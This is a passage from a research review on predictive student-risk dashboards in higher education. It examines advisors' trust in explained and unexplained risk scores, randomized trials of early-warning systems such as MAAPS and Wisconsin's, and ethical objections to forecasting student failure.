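### Advisors facing an unexplained score

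Twelve people at a European university and 14 at a Latin American one tested LADA, the dashboard with the traffic light. The European group had six professional advisors and six PhD students with no advising experience. The Latin American group had eight professors who advise and six bachelor students. Everyone planned the next semester for real but anonymized students: one doing well, one with some difficulties, and one who had failed many courses. They used both their university's usual tools and the dashboard, which showed a chance of success and an indicator of prediction quality but did not explain the prediction.

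The European advisors' answers fit this argument. On a five-point scale, their median confidence in their plans was 3 with the dashboard and 4 with their usual tools. Their median answer on whether the dashboard had helped them decide more accurately was 1.5. One said, "I never trust models other people make, I don't understand them."

The Latin American professors also asked for a more transparent prediction, but they trusted the one they had. Their confidence was 4 with either set of tools, and their median answer on accuracy was also 4. *LADA* points to two differences that might explain this. The European advisors were full-time professionals who preferred their own expertise, and they previously had little advising software, while the professors already used some. With six people in one group and eight in the other, chance could also explain much of the difference in trust. Still, the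 result is evidence that an unexplained score doesn't always put advisors off.

The more worrying behaviour came from people who did trust the model. The European advisors usually drew up a plan from the student's record and then looked at the light. The PhD students, who had the least knowledge to judge the prediction, let it steer them the most. They added courses one at a time, checked the light after each, and tried to get it as high as possible. They were also more confident with the dashboard than without it (4 against 3).

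### Comparing the model with one's own picture of success

A 2021 study by Scheers and De Laet at KU Leuven combined explanations with an interactive control in a dashboard for advising aspiring students. Advisors start with little information because these students have no university grades yet and Flemish rules prevent schools from passing their academic records on to the university. A black-box model predicted the student's success, and a separate explainer showed how each input had affected the prediction.

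The researchers designed two dashboards to display the prediction and the explainer's output, and added a what-if simulation to both. They tested the dashboards with 13 participants.

The combination helped participants compare the model with their own mental model of what makes a student succeed, which challenged their understanding and influenced their trust in the model. For example, an advisor who believes that study habits matter most might change that input from poor to good and see the prediction hardly change. She may decide that the model is missing something, or she may start to doubt her own belief. Her trust could rise or fall, so "influenced" is a more careful word than "increased". Lowering an advisor's trust is useful when there is a good reason for it.

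A test with 13 people is enough to show how a tool gets used. If one advisor in four would misread a chart, there is about a 98% chance that at least one of the 13 will do so. But 13 people are too few to show how common a reaction is. If 9 of them said they trusted the model more, the true share among advisors could be anywhere from about 40% to 90%. A study of this kind also has no group using the prediction without the explanation, so it can't separate the effects of the explainer, the slider and the novelty of a new tool.

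As part of the same work at KU Leuven, *Do student advisors prefer explanations using local linear approximations (LIME) or rules* (2021) found that student advisors preferred LIME's weighted list to a rule-based explanation because the list was more nuanced. This finding is useful to designers, but it doesn't show which format helps advisors spot bad predictions.

When people compare an explanation with their own view, they may trust it just because the two agree. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) reports 21 interviews in which educators first ranked the four behaviours they thought best separated passing from failing students, then saw explanations from three methods and chose the one they trusted most. They tended to trust the explanation that matched what they already believed, and because their beliefs differed, so did their choices.

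The educators' picks matched the explanation they trusted only 29% of the time for passing and 23% for failing, so prior belief can't fully explain their trust. But explainers differ even on the same model, so a reader can easily find one that fits her beliefs. An advisor who checks a model against her own beliefs will catch its errors only where those beliefs are right.

### Confirmation in the advising room

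Advisors often found confirmation in AdVizor, the Canadian system that generates many possible futures for a student. Its designers tested it in ten mock sessions with four advisors, each with at least five years' experience, and students who played invented characters. The advisors tried different course combinations. One entered four courses and saw mostly favourable futures, then added the fifth course the student wanted and saw some of them shift towards withdrawal. She tried other combinations until all the futures looked safe.

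Three of the four advisors said the display confirmed their own deductions and gave them more credibility. They continued to rely on experience, and all four said they would use such a system in future. Only one showed the screen to her students, and one student didn't know the advisor was using an extra tool.

These conditions were favorable. *AdVizor* notes that the participants were more open than most to predictive models, and a researcher had to help at the start of six sessions. Because the students were playing characters, no later outcome could show whether the advice was good. The gain in credibility therefore deserves some suspicion, since a chart can make an advisor more persuasive even when she is wrong.

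*Explainability in Predictive Learning Dashboards*, a 2026 conference review of 22 empirical studies published from 2015 to 2025, finds a similar gap in the wider literature, between technical explainability and pedagogical usability. For example, an advisor with 15 minutes needs to know whether to talk about money or coursework, and can't tell which from Lena's SHAP value of 0.45 for unpaid fees.

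Studies of educators and students have also tended to measure attitudes. *Assessing Perceived Trust and Satisfaction with Multiple Explanation Techniques* (2023) compared how eight techniques affected the trust and satisfaction of science and engineering students. Wang, Bian and Chen (2024), in *Using explainable AI to unravel classroom dialogue analysis*, looked at teachers' trust, acceptance of the technology and mental load. All of these could improve without the predictions becoming more accurate.

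### Students who approved of the simpler tree

The largest experiment on student-risk explanations suggests that they do increase trust in the predictions, at least slightly. Lünich and Keller (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Academic Performance Prediction*, surveyed 1,047 students in Germany through an online panel. They preregistered their hypotheses and randomly assigned each student to see one of four versions of a decision tree that predicted dropout. The tree was either simple, with two levels of decisions, or complex, with up to five, and a line below it gave its accuracy as either 95% or 65%.

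The students then rated two kinds of fairness. Informational fairness concerned the explanation, for example whether the reasons for the prediction were understandable. Distributive fairness concerned the result, including whether the prediction was fair and whether it put anyone at an undue disadvantage.

| | Effect on informational fairness | Effect on distributive fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Simple tree instead of complex | 0.16 | 0.12 |
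| 95% accuracy instead of 65% | 0.03 | −0.01 |

These effects are standardized, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The effects of simplicity are small, and those of accuracy are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The sample was large enough that an accuracy effect as big as the simplicity effect is unlikely.

The students had noticed the accuracy figure. When asked whether the tree showed high accuracy, those who saw 95% gave average ratings of 3.3 to 3.4 out of 5, and those who saw 65% gave 2.8 to 2.9. That difference of about half a point is small, given that the less accurate tree makes seven times as many errors. At a university where 20% of students leave, a tree with 65% accuracy would be right less often than one that flagged nobody.

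Accuracy did not affect students' ratings of informational fairness, which is unsurprising because people can understand the reasons behind a poor prediction. The same result for distributive fairness is harder to justify. Students rated a model that is wrong about a third of students just as fair as one that is wrong about a twentieth, even though the first model's errors will put some students at a disadvantage.

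Students who said they understood the explanation rated it as much fairer on both measures (0.69 and 0.43), but nobody tested whether they could read the tree. The link between reported understanding and perceived distributive fairness was weaker among students who trusted their university more, which suggests that some students rely on the institution instead of following the reasoning.

So a university could raise approval of its risk scores slightly by drawing a simpler tree, even if that tree predicted worse. A vendor who wanted happy users would have little reason to fix the model. This warning should not be overstated, because Lünich and Keller measured fairness, not trust, and they point out that participants faced no consequences from the model's errors. A student who saw their own name beside the prediction might care a lot more about the 65%. Lünich and Keller also suggest that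 people may treat accuracy as a reason to use a system at all, rather than as part of its fairness.

Another possible reason is that each student saw only one tree, and 65% is hard to judge without another figure to compare it with. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which 196 people rated two machine learners shown with different percentages of certainty. They trusted the more certain one clearly more (an effect size of about 0.7). This time the question was about trust, and everyone could compare the two figures. An advisor normally has only one model and one number, as the German students did.

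### What warranted trust would look like

Trust in a prediction is warranted when people rely on it as much as its accuracy justifies, which researchers also call calibrated trust. Over-reliance means accepting wrong predictions, and under-reliance means rejecting correct ones.

An explanation that makes people agree more often will reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance. The model from earlier in this report flagged 250 of 1,000 students, 120 correctly and 130 as false alarms. If explanations persuade an advisor to accept 80% of both kinds of flag instead of 60%, she accepts 24 more correct flags and 26 more false alarms. An explanation that raised her acceptance of correct flags to 80% but lowered her acceptance of false alarms to 40% would also add 24 correct flags, and she would accept 26 fewer false alarms.

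| | No explanation | Explanation that persuades | Explanation that informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flags accepted | 72 | 96 | 96 |
| False alarms accepted | 78 | 104 | 52 |
| Flags judged correctly | 124 | 122 | 174 |

With the persuasive explanation, the advisor agrees with the model far more often but judges two fewer flags correctly. A survey asking whether she trusted the dashboard more would show a success in both cases. To tell them apart, an experiment has to include wrong predictions and count how many of them people accept.

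### Do explanations help people reject wrong predictions?

Tang and Bosch (2025), in *Human-crafted Features in Machine Learning Increase Trust but Risk Over-reliance*, ran an experiment with 179 American college students. The participants saw data about anonymous students and predicted whether each had passed. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. At first they got basic information about the model, and as the task went on they also got the importance of each input and then SHAP charts. The best performers earned a bonus.

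The researchers varied the model's inputs, which the participants also saw. Human experts chose some, such as the number of test scores above the class average. A program called Featuretools generated others, such as the highest running count of assignments submitted. The strangest came from another program, TSFRESH, such as the correlation of a line drawn through a student's average mouse clicks. All the models were about equally accurate, at 70% to 75%.

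Participants trusted expert inputs most at the start, with a median rating of 3.52 out of 5 against about 3 for the others. They also accepted the most wrong predictions with expert inputs, an average of 2.41 per person, compared with 2.34 for Featuretools and 1.81 for TSFRESH. They rejected the fewest correct predictions with expert inputs (0.88 on average) and the most with TSFRESH (3.42).

The published averages allow a rough calculation of how well people told good predictions from bad ones. For each type of input, the counts of right and wrong decisions add up to 12, so each person apparently judged 12 predictions per type. The model was wrong in nine rounds in all. If those were spread evenly, three of the 12 predictions were wrong for each type, which gives these rates:

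| Inputs | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Designed by experts | 90% | 80% |
| Featuretools | 80% | 78% |
| TSFRESH | 62% | 60% |

On this reading, familiar inputs made people agree with the model more but improved their judgement only slightly. Participants with expert inputs were right about 73% of the time, but would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted every prediction. They weren't careless, since they spent longer on decisions with expert inputs than with the other two types.

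The experiment compared explanations that people could relate to with explanations they couldn't. Everyone eventually saw SHAP charts, so it doesn't show how explanations compare with none. Tang and Bosch suggest that familiarity may make people overconfident about how well they understand the model, so that they check less for errors. That would fit the German result, where a sense of understanding was associated with approval.

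Evidence from outside education points the same way. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tested interfaces that explain an AI system's advice, including one that lets users ask questions in conversation. People with these interfaces over-relied on the system more, partly because they understood and trusted it more. Participants who trusted the system more agreed with it and switched to its answer more often, but they were worse at keeping their own correct answer when the system was wrong. These results cast doubt on the idea that letting people question a model protects them from its mistakes.

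*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of the field, argues from earlier experiments that an explanation can make people less critical, because they take its presence as a general sign of competence without evaluating its content. In one of those studies, when the model was wrong, people performed best under the conditions they liked and trusted least. The critique favours designs that require effort from users, such as asking them why a recommendation might be wrong before they can accept it.

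If the mere presence of an explanation raises trust, then comparing an explanation with no explanation is a poor test of its content. In *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, Ooge, Kato and Verbert studied adolescents' trust in recommended exercises. They advise researchers to include a placebo, which looks like an explanation but offers no real insight into the system. Any extra trust in the real explanation over the placebo would then come from its content. Dashboard studies could easily adopt this method. If a placebo raised advisors' trust as much as SHAP explanations do, that would suggest the content of the SHAP explanations was not what raised it.

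*Adjust for Trust* (2025) instead proposes showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low. It builds on earlier findings that long written explanations cause over-reliance because readers accept plausible text without checking it. It describes an experiment based on the hypothesis that this approach will reduce under-reliance without an equal rise in over-reliance. On a campus, the software would have to estimate how much each advisor trusts it, and advisors might well object to being scored.

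### When a language model does the explaining

Generative AI adds fluent text to a dashboard. Chen (2025), in *When learning analytics dashboard is explainable*, tested this with 39 university students who were not native English speakers. Each student wrote an abstract for a research paper with help from a chatbot, while a dashboard used a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to score the draft and the quality of the student's questions.

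For 17 of the students, the dashboard showed only charts. The other 22 could also click on a score to read the model's chain of reasoning and its suggestions for improvement, and they could ask follow-up questions if they disagreed. The two groups wrote about equally good abstracts, scoring 14.9 out of 21 with charts alone and 15.7 with the full version. In a ten-question test on how to write abstracts, the group with explanations scored 90% and the charts-only group 82%, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.026).

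So the explanations may have taught students something about the task, which is a benefit whether or not anyone trusted the scores more. But the gap is less than one question, and because the students took the test only afterwards, some of it could have been there at the start. Chen hoped that the chance to ask questions would foster trust but did not measure it. The experiment also didn't include deliberately wrong scores, which would have shown whether students could use the model's reasoning to catch a mistake. And the students could compare the feedback with the piece of writing being scored, while Lena has nothing similar to check a prediction about next year against.

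Students may rely on such a tool even if they don't trust it. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) studied eight students who compared explanations written by people with explanations written by AI. The students trusted human experts more but relied on the AI more, because it was anonymous and easy to reach and they feared that a person would judge them. The sample is tiny, but the mechanism is believable, and it would apply to a student who reads a risk explanation at midnight instead of booking an appointment. A questionnaire about trust would not measure this reliance.

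*Designing Visual Explanations and Learner Controls to Engage Adolescents* (2024) reports four small studies of a tool that lets learners set the difficulty of their exercises and see the likely effect in a what-if display. Explanations of why the system had chosen an exercise did not always meet the adolescents' needs, although teachers could benefit from them. University students are older, but most of them do not assess predictions as part of their work either.

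### What would give an advisor good grounds

An explanation shows which inputs moved a score, but trust should depend on how often similar scores turn out to be right. This difference explains much of the evidence above. Lena's SHAP chart, for example, doesn't show whether the model is right about 55% or 90% of students like her.

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) propose showing the model's confidence in each prediction so that people know when to rely on it. They add that this depends on the probabilities being well calibrated. The Washington model was trained on a balanced sample, so its probabilities would be poorly calibrated without a correction.

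Good calibration may not be enough either. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, found that calibrating a model did not by itself bring people's decisions closer to its predictions. People tend to act as if small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller. When the researchers adjusted the displayed scores to allow for this, decisions followed the predictions more closely, but participants' reported trust in the model was the same whatever the method. A university that copied the adjustment would be showing advisors scores it did not believe were accurate in order to influence their decisions, which seems a poor basis for trust even if it works.

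There is still a good case for explanations, because they can expose an error when the advisor has information that the model lacks, as Lena's advisor does about the week in hospital. The participants in the experiments above had no such information because they were judging strangers from a few columns of data. The experiments may therefore understate how much explanations help an experienced advisor who knows the student. They are probably a fair guide for a novice, or for an advisor with 350 students she has mostly never met.

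A university could test this with its own records. It would choose past students whose outcomes are known, including many whom the model got wrong. Advisors who had not worked with these students would read the notes from the time, since the students' former advisors would remember what happened. Some would see only the score, some the score with a real explanation and a slider, and some the score with a placebo explanation. The university would then count how many wrong flags each group accepted.

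## Do advisors and students do better with these dashboards?

Universities usually justify collecting and scoring student data on the grounds that it helps students, so whether the collection is proportionate depends partly on how much it helps. A dashboard that led to 50 more graduates in every 1,000 students could justify a good deal of monitoring, but one that led to none would have no benefit to weigh against the cost, the false alarms and the loss of privacy.

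A university can check a prediction against its records. Measuring whether a warning helped a student is harder, because the university would have to know what the student would have done without it. The best-known early claims of benefit did not address this problem.

### Course Signals and the missing leavers

Purdue reported much higher retention among students who took courses with Signals, its traffic-light system. Matthew Pistilli, Kimberly Arnold and Matthew Bethune wrote in EDUCAUSE Review in 2012 that after four years Purdue had retained 87% of students who took at least one Signals course and 69% of those who took none. The figure was 93% among the 207 students who took two or more. Later publicity put the gain at 21%.

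Mike Caulfield, who worked in educational technology, argued in *Why the Course Signals Math Does Not Add Up* (2013), a post on his blog Hapgood, that staying at university probably led students to take Signals courses, rather than the other way round. Students who stay take more courses, so they have more chances to take one that uses Signals.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Of 10,000 new students, 2,000 take 4 courses each and leave after one term. The other 8,000 take 10 courses each and finish the year. Every course has a 25% chance of using the traffic light, which has no effect on anyone. The chance of never taking a course that uses it is 0.75⁴, or 32%, for a student who leaves and 0.75¹⁰, or 6%, for one who stays.

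| Signals courses taken | Left after one term | Finished the year | Share who finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 633 | 450 | 42% |
| One | 844 | 1,502 | 64% |
| Two or more | 523 | 6,048 | 92% |

A traffic-light warning that has no effect can appear to more than double retention. Alfred Essa, then at the publisher McGraw-Hill, showed the same thing in a simulation where students received chocolates instead of taking Signals courses. e-Literate's *Course Signals Effectiveness Data Appears to be Meaningless* reported that students with more chocolates stayed longer, but only because students who stay longer collect more chocolates.

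Caulfield also predicted that the link between taking just one Signals course and retention would disappear as Signals spread, because more of the students who left early would have taken one. At first, one-year retention was 97% for students with one Signals course and 83% for students with none. Two years later the gap was gone. Purdue could have dealt with the problem by comparing only students who finished the first year with a full load, but it had not done so, according to Caulfield's summary in EDUCAUSE Review, *What the Course Signals "Kerfuffle" is About* (2013).

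The critics did not dispute Purdue's results for grades within a course. In statistics, for example, 57% of students earned an A or B with Signals, against 30% in an earlier term with the same professor. This comparison is fairer, but it assumes that nothing else changed between the two terms. Caulfield had already noticed in *Course Signals and Analytics* (2012) that two-year retention among students who took no Signals courses rose from 73% to 82% between 2007 and 2009. Something other than Signals was improving retention at Purdue, and it may have improved grades too.

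### Georgia State's decade of change

Georgia State University in Atlanta is now the most frequently cited success story. It nearly doubled its graduation rate over a decade, and its advisors received early alerts from predictive analytics. But Kyte and colleagues describe the alerts as part of a "slew of strategies". The university also ran a central advising office, made degree planning routine, and gave grants of up to $2,500 to clear students' unpaid balances so they could stay enrolled. An evaluation suggests that the grants shortened students' time to graduation.

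A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the alerts from the effects of the advisors, the money or changes in who enrols. To do that, a university needs a comparison group of similar students who don't receive what it is testing. Georgia State later led a trial with such a group.

### The trial at eleven universities

The trial, called Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success (MAAPS), began in autumn 2016 at eleven large American public universities. The research organisation Ithaka S+R evaluated it and reported the six-year results in *MAAPS Advising Experiment*. All the students came from low-income families or were the first in their family to attend college. Ithaka S+R randomly assigned about half of them to a dedicated advisor, and most of these advisors started with 150 students or fewer. The advisor reviewed their degree plans, received alerts when they went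 off track and contacted them early. The rest received their university's usual advising. The final analysis covered 10,037 students.

After six years, 70% of students had graduated in both the group with extra advising and the group without it. The share who had graduated or were still enrolled was 76% with the extra advising and 77% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because the study included so many students, its results make an average gain in the graduation rate of more than about two percentage points unlikely.

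Results differed between universities. At Georgia State, 68% of the students with the extra advising graduated, compared with 61% of those without it. At the University of California, Riverside, the share who had graduated or were still enrolled was five percentage points lower among students with the extra advising.

Ithaka S+R counted a result as significant if chance would produce it less than 10% of the time. It tested two outcomes at each of eleven universities, and two of the 22 results were significant, about as many as would be expected if the programme had no effect anywhere. The results at both universities therefore call for caution. The Georgia State result is still the more believable one, because its p-value was lower (0.018 against 0.060) and Georgia State continued the programme for all six years, while the others stopped after three.

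Nearly all of Georgia State's gain came from Black students, whose graduation rate was 70% with the extra advising and 55% without. For other students the rates were 69% and 68%. Ithaka S+R suggests that Black students may have benefited because they received more of the programme. They averaged 23 contacts with advisors over four years, compared with 21 for other students, but that difference seems unlikely to explain much of a 15-point gain.

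The control group at Georgia State also had data-based advising and early outreach, in a less intensive form. The trial therefore measured the effect of more advising on students who already had the alerts, so even if the whole gain is real, it isn't due to the software.

*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) used logs of 5,269 meetings in which advisors in the Georgia State trial ticked off which of 20 kinds of help they had given. For each kind, the researchers tested whether it was linked to students' later results after accounting for the data an algorithm could have used. A link would suggest that advisors were acting on information the algorithm lacked. Five kinds of help showed a link, and these made up about two thirds of all the help given. The advisors' notes mention personal circumstances, money trouble and career goals. The researchers say that a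 link is necessary for this sort of expertise but doesn't prove it. They also didn't have the risk scores that advisors saw at the time.

Early reports of the trial were more favorable. *Proactive Advising*, a web page by the University Innovation Alliance, the network of universities that ran the trial, lists positive results at five campuses as of autumn 2019, three of them statistically significant. By the sixth year, only Georgia State's positive result remained.

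### Adding a warning to ordinary counselling

MAAPS changed the advisor, the caseload and the planning together, so a Dutch experiment comes closer to testing a dashboard by itself. In *Early warning systems for more effective student counselling in higher education*, Plak, Cornelisz and colleagues (2022) ran a randomized field experiment at a large university that gave counsellors risk information about individual first-year students. The predictions were accurate, but counselling with the warnings did not reduce dropout or improve students' results. The researchers suggest that counsellors may also need feedback they can act on and recommended ways of helping.

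Contacting students has had better results in some places. *Stabilising Learner Trajectories* (Susnjak, Bakhshov and Mathrani, 2025) cites a large trial at the Open University in Britain, in which staff sent motivational messages to randomly selected students with a predicted 31% to 40% chance of completion. Significantly more of those students stayed. The paper's own study covers 1,859 students at Massey University in New Zealand. A support team contacted them by email, phone or text, using a daily risk score as one of its main guides. Compared with similar students who were not contacted, they failed fewer courses and earned higher grades. They may also have progressed faster towards their degrees, but that estimate was too uncertain to rely on.

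The Massey study was not randomized, but it addresses the error that distorted the Purdue figures, which researchers call immortal time bias. A student whom the team calls in May must still be attending then, but some uncontacted students on the enrolment list stopped attending in March without telling anyone. To reduce this bias, Susnjak and colleagues matched students mainly on their risk scores from the month before the contact. The score draws on daily online activity, so it would already have dropped for someone who had stopped attending.

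The researchers could not match students on traits missing from the records, such as motivation. If the team tended to call the students it thought it could still help, the comparison would make the calls look more effective than they were. The Massey study and the Open University trial both compare contacted and uncontacted students with similar scores, so they provide evidence for contacting students but don't show that the score chose the right ones to contact.

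In 2024, Curtin University in Australia ran a trial with first-year students it had identified as academically at risk. *The impact of tailored student management practices*, from the Australian Centre for Student Equity and Success (ACSES), describes how researchers randomly divided the students into groups and offered extra help to some of the groups. According to Higher Education Whisperer (2025), a lecturer's blog, students with the extra help were more likely to withdraw early, which kept a fail off their record, but no more likely to pass. Whether the trial succeeded therefore depends on whether early withdrawal counts as success.

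Withdrawing early may well be good for a student who was going to fail anyway. It would lower the university's failure rate without changing its completion rate, so supporters and critics of dashboards could both cite this trial accurately.

### Wrong students, no action, or no benefit

A dashboard can fail to help students because the model flags the wrong ones, because nobody acts on the flags, or because the action doesn't help them. Each problem needs a different remedy, but a finding of "no effect" is not enough to tell which one occurred.

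Bad prediction is the easiest explanation to rule out. The Dutch system predicted accurately, and the Massey model had an AUC of 0.89. Both ranked students well enough to guide a support team. A university with a model like these would gain little from a slightly better algorithm.

It seems common for nobody to act on these dashboards. Kyte and colleagues surveyed advisors before and after the release of the home-built dashboard that counts each student's risk factors, and 58 answered both times. There was no significant change in how often advisors said they used student data to spot problems, whether they reached out to students first, or what they talked about in meetings. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average for using data to find students in need went from 2.29 to 2.12. The 33 advisors who used the dashboard at least occasionally showed no significant change either. A survey this small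 could miss a modest change, and the advisors were describing their own behaviour, but the interviews that followed make the result easy to believe.

Of the 27 advisors interviewed, 9 didn't know the dashboard, 13 knew it but didn't use it, and 5 used it. More than half of those who knew it thought it repeated information they could get more easily elsewhere. About half of all advisors preferred their own spreadsheets and reports. Twenty remembered learning earlier tools that the university had soon replaced or withdrawn, and saw little reason to learn another. One advisor objected that the dashboard treated a recent change of major as a risk, when exploring is part of what college is for.

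These advisors had caseloads of hundreds of students. They said they were too busy to learn the dashboard, though it was supposed to save them time, and too busy to follow up with more students even if they had learned it. When they listed the difficulties of their work, they mentioned university policies and procedures 65 times and caseloads 42 times, but never a lack of data. A clearer explanation of the risk factors might have increased their trust, but it would not have given them more time.

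Some of the MAAPS universities had the same trouble. A few had no working alert system for the first half of the programme. At others, the software did not send alerts, so advisors had to search the data themselves. Eight universities gave students a MAAPS advisor in addition to their usual one, and students often preferred the advisor they already had. Six lost staff, which pushed caseloads far above 150. Ithaka S+R thinks these problems, the early end of the programme and the pandemic probably explain the lack of a positive effect. That may be right, but a university buying such a system today should expect some of the same problems.

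The third possibility is that staff act and the action doesn't help. In trials at Nottingham Trent and Sheffield Hallam, students at risk of failing or withdrawing received an email about the support available, and a randomly chosen group also got a call from a student adviser. TASO, the British centre that commissioned the trials, reports in *Using learning analytics to prompt student support interventions* that the call made no measurable difference to engagement at either university. Everyone got the email, so the trials don't show whether it was better than no contact. Staff at Nottingham Trent tried to call each student in the call group at most twice, and some may never have answered.

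A university can tell the second and third failures apart only if it records what its staff did after each flag. Without that record, it can't know whether to respond to a result like the Dutch one with more counsellors or with different advice. It also can't show what it did for the students it flagged, which matters if flagging them creates a duty to help.

### Would the name of the school have been enough?

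Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, which ran from 2012 to 2023, gave middle schools a risk score for each pupil. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) studied four cohorts, about 215,000 pupils, in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*. The scores ranked pupils well, with an AUC of 0.80. About 97% of pupils labelled low-risk finished high school on time, compared with fewer than 70% of those labelled high-risk.

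To find out whether the label helped, the researchers compared pupils just on either side of the state's cutoff. These pupils are nearly identical except that some are labelled high-risk and the others moderate-risk, so a jump in graduation rates at the cutoff would be due to the label. The researchers estimated a gain of about 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 12, so the label may have helped a good deal or not at all. If it failed, nobody can tell why, because, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes, there is no systematic record of what schools did for the pupils it flagged.

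Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether individual risk scores were necessary. They trained one model on all the data, including test scores and attendance, and another only on facts about the school and district, such as size, budget and average income. From each model they took the riskiest 11% of pupils, the same share that the state labelled high-risk. Of the pupils chosen using individual data, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those chosen using only school and district data.

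Of the 1,000 pupils on each list, 390 on the individual-score list and 320 on the school-data list would not graduate on time. The researchers argue that the difference hardly matters, because help that raises anyone's chance of graduating by 5 points would produce 50 extra graduates from either list. This assumes help works equally well for everyone who isn't almost certain to graduate. If it instead worked for one in ten of the pupils who would otherwise not graduate on time, it would produce 39 extra graduates from the individual-score list and 32 from the school-data list. School-level targeting also misses struggling pupils in good schools, though those schools have more staff time to spare for them.

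This result probably doesn't carry over directly to a single university. It arises because Wisconsin's school districts are sharply divided by income and race, and five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts. Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying it even to New York City. Students at one university share a campus, a budget and a support office, so a model can't use those facts to tell them apart. In the Virginia colleges described earlier, more detailed individual records improved predictions considerably.

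Universities can make the same comparison, with the degree programme or the first-year course in place of the school. At Massey, a student's programme was among the strongest inputs to the risk score, alongside recent failures and withdrawals. A university could draw up one list from the full model and another from programme and last term's failed courses, then count how many of the students who eventually left were on each. If the simpler list did nearly as well, the university would have little reason to track how often students log in. It might also find that a few courses account for many of the failures, and improving a course such as first-year statistics would help students whom no advisor ever calls.

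## What is wrong, if anything, with predicting that a student will fail?

Some critics would object to Lena's score even if it were accurate and an advisor phoned her the day it turned red. They think a forecast of failure can hurt a student even when staff mean well, or can wrong her without doing any harm that shows up in a graduation rate. A university may answer one of these objections and still not answer another.

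### Can a forecast of failure cause the failure?

A student, Lena, might open the course page, see a red risk rating, decide she isn't cut out for university and stop going to lectures. Her statistics lecturer might see the same rating and give her the benefit of the doubt a little less often. If she leaves in June, the university will record the prediction as correct, even though it may have contributed to her leaving.

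Rubel and Jones, in *Student Privacy in Learning Analytics*, describe how learning analytics can influence both students and instructors. A student may conclude, "I'm a red student; therefore, I'm no good." An instructor who can see that a student left every online lecture until the day before the test might mark her more harshly, even though her preparation doesn't count toward the grade.

The model's accuracy would not reveal whether its warnings drive students to leave. Suppose 100 students each have a 50% chance of leaving, and the model wrongly puts them at 55%. If the warning discourages five who would have stayed, 55 leave and the score looks perfectly calibrated. If the warning helps and only 45 leave, the same model looks as if it overestimates the risk. So a university can't answer the objection by showing that its scores are well calibrated.

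The best-known evidence is about schoolteachers' expectations, not risk scores. In the 1960s the psychologist Robert Rosenthal and the school principal Lenore Jacobson told teachers at a Californian elementary school that certain pupils, in fact chosen at random, were about to bloom. A year later those pupils had gained more on an IQ test than their classmates, mainly in the youngest grades. Others disputed the result. In 1984 Stephen Raudenbush combined 18 such experiments and found that teachers who had already taught the children for more than a couple of weeks hardly responded to the false information.

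These experiments raised teachers' expectations with invented information, while a risk score lowers advisors' expectations with information that is partly true. Advisors also don't grade students. But an advisor with 350 students, most of whom she has never met, is in much the same position as a teacher in the first week of term, when the experiments found the largest effects.

There is less evidence about risk scores themselves. The Wisconsin estimate makes it unlikely that the high-risk label lowered graduation rates by more than about 2 points, and the Dutch trial showed no sign of harm from its warnings to counsellors. Both results include the effect of any help staff gave, which could have hidden some harm. The warnings also went to staff, so neither study is much evidence about the effect on a student who reads one alone.

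### Students who saw predicted grades while planning a term

Méndez, Galárraga and Chiluiza (2021), in *Showing Academic Performance Predictions during Term Planning*, showed predictions to students at ESPOL, an engineering university in Ecuador. The tool predicts a grade for each course a student adds to next term's plan, and a "Why?" button opens a SHAP explanation.

In the first study, 12 computer science students planned a term for a fictional student, choosing from nine courses borrowed from other computer science programmes. Beforehand, they said they usually based their plans on the number of courses, the balance of hard and easy ones, or the order of the programme. Afterwards, all 12 said the predicted grades had mattered most. Their final plans ranked at the 96th percentile of all the plans they had tried, measured by the upper end of the predicted grade average, and they often ignored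 the workload.

The second study, which analysed data from 79 students, did not find this grade-chasing, possibly because the tool no longer showed the overall grade average. Each student planned once without predictions and then four times with them. Some saw fairly exact displays, such as a number or a range, and others saw vague ones, such as a coloured bar or a cartoon face.

| | No prediction | Exact displays |
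|---|---|---|
| Average predicted grade of chosen courses (out of 10) | 7.3 | 7.6 to 7.7 |
| Average weekly hours per chosen course | 4.3 | 3.8 to 4.0 |

The rise in predicted grades was statistically significant for all four exact displays, and the fall in workload was significant for two of them. The vague displays made no significant difference to either. Students always made the plan without predictions first, so practice could explain some of the change, though students with vague displays had the same practice.

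A lighter term might be good sense, and it is what many advisors would suggest to a student in trouble. It might also mean that students avoid a hard course they could have passed. This experiment can't tell the two apart, because the student was fictional and nobody ever took the courses. For the same reason it is no test of self-belief, since nobody read their own name beside a forecast of failure. (EAB's Major Explorer, which shows real students how their risk would change in another major, raises the worry about avoidance more sharply.)

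Méndez and colleagues also cite two earlier findings. Students felt social anxiety when a dashboard compared them with their peers, but students who saw charts of their performance in a meeting with an advisor became more motivated. If both findings are correct, the label does less harm when somebody is there to discuss it.

### Judged by other people's records

Lena's 55% risk of leaving is based on what happened to earlier students with records like hers, and she had no say in being grouped with them. Of 100 students with her score, about 45 can be expected to stay, and nothing on the screen shows whether she is one of them. *Global guidelines* (Slade and Tait, 2019), written for an international council of distance-learning institutions, stresses that such predictions rest on "students like you" and that students are more than their visible data.

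Slade and Prinsloo, in *Learning Analytics*, fear that universities will hand out support according to a student's group instead of her needs. They also argue that a student's identity keeps changing while she studies, so an old record can lead a university to judge her by who she used to be. They want student data to expire, and they want universities to give students with poor forecasts extra chances to prove the forecasts wrong.

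Advisors also judge students by what similar students did. A professor who suggests a lighter plan after a failed course is generalizing from earlier students, though from fewer of them and from memory. If it is wrong to judge a person this way, then much ordinary advising is wrong too.

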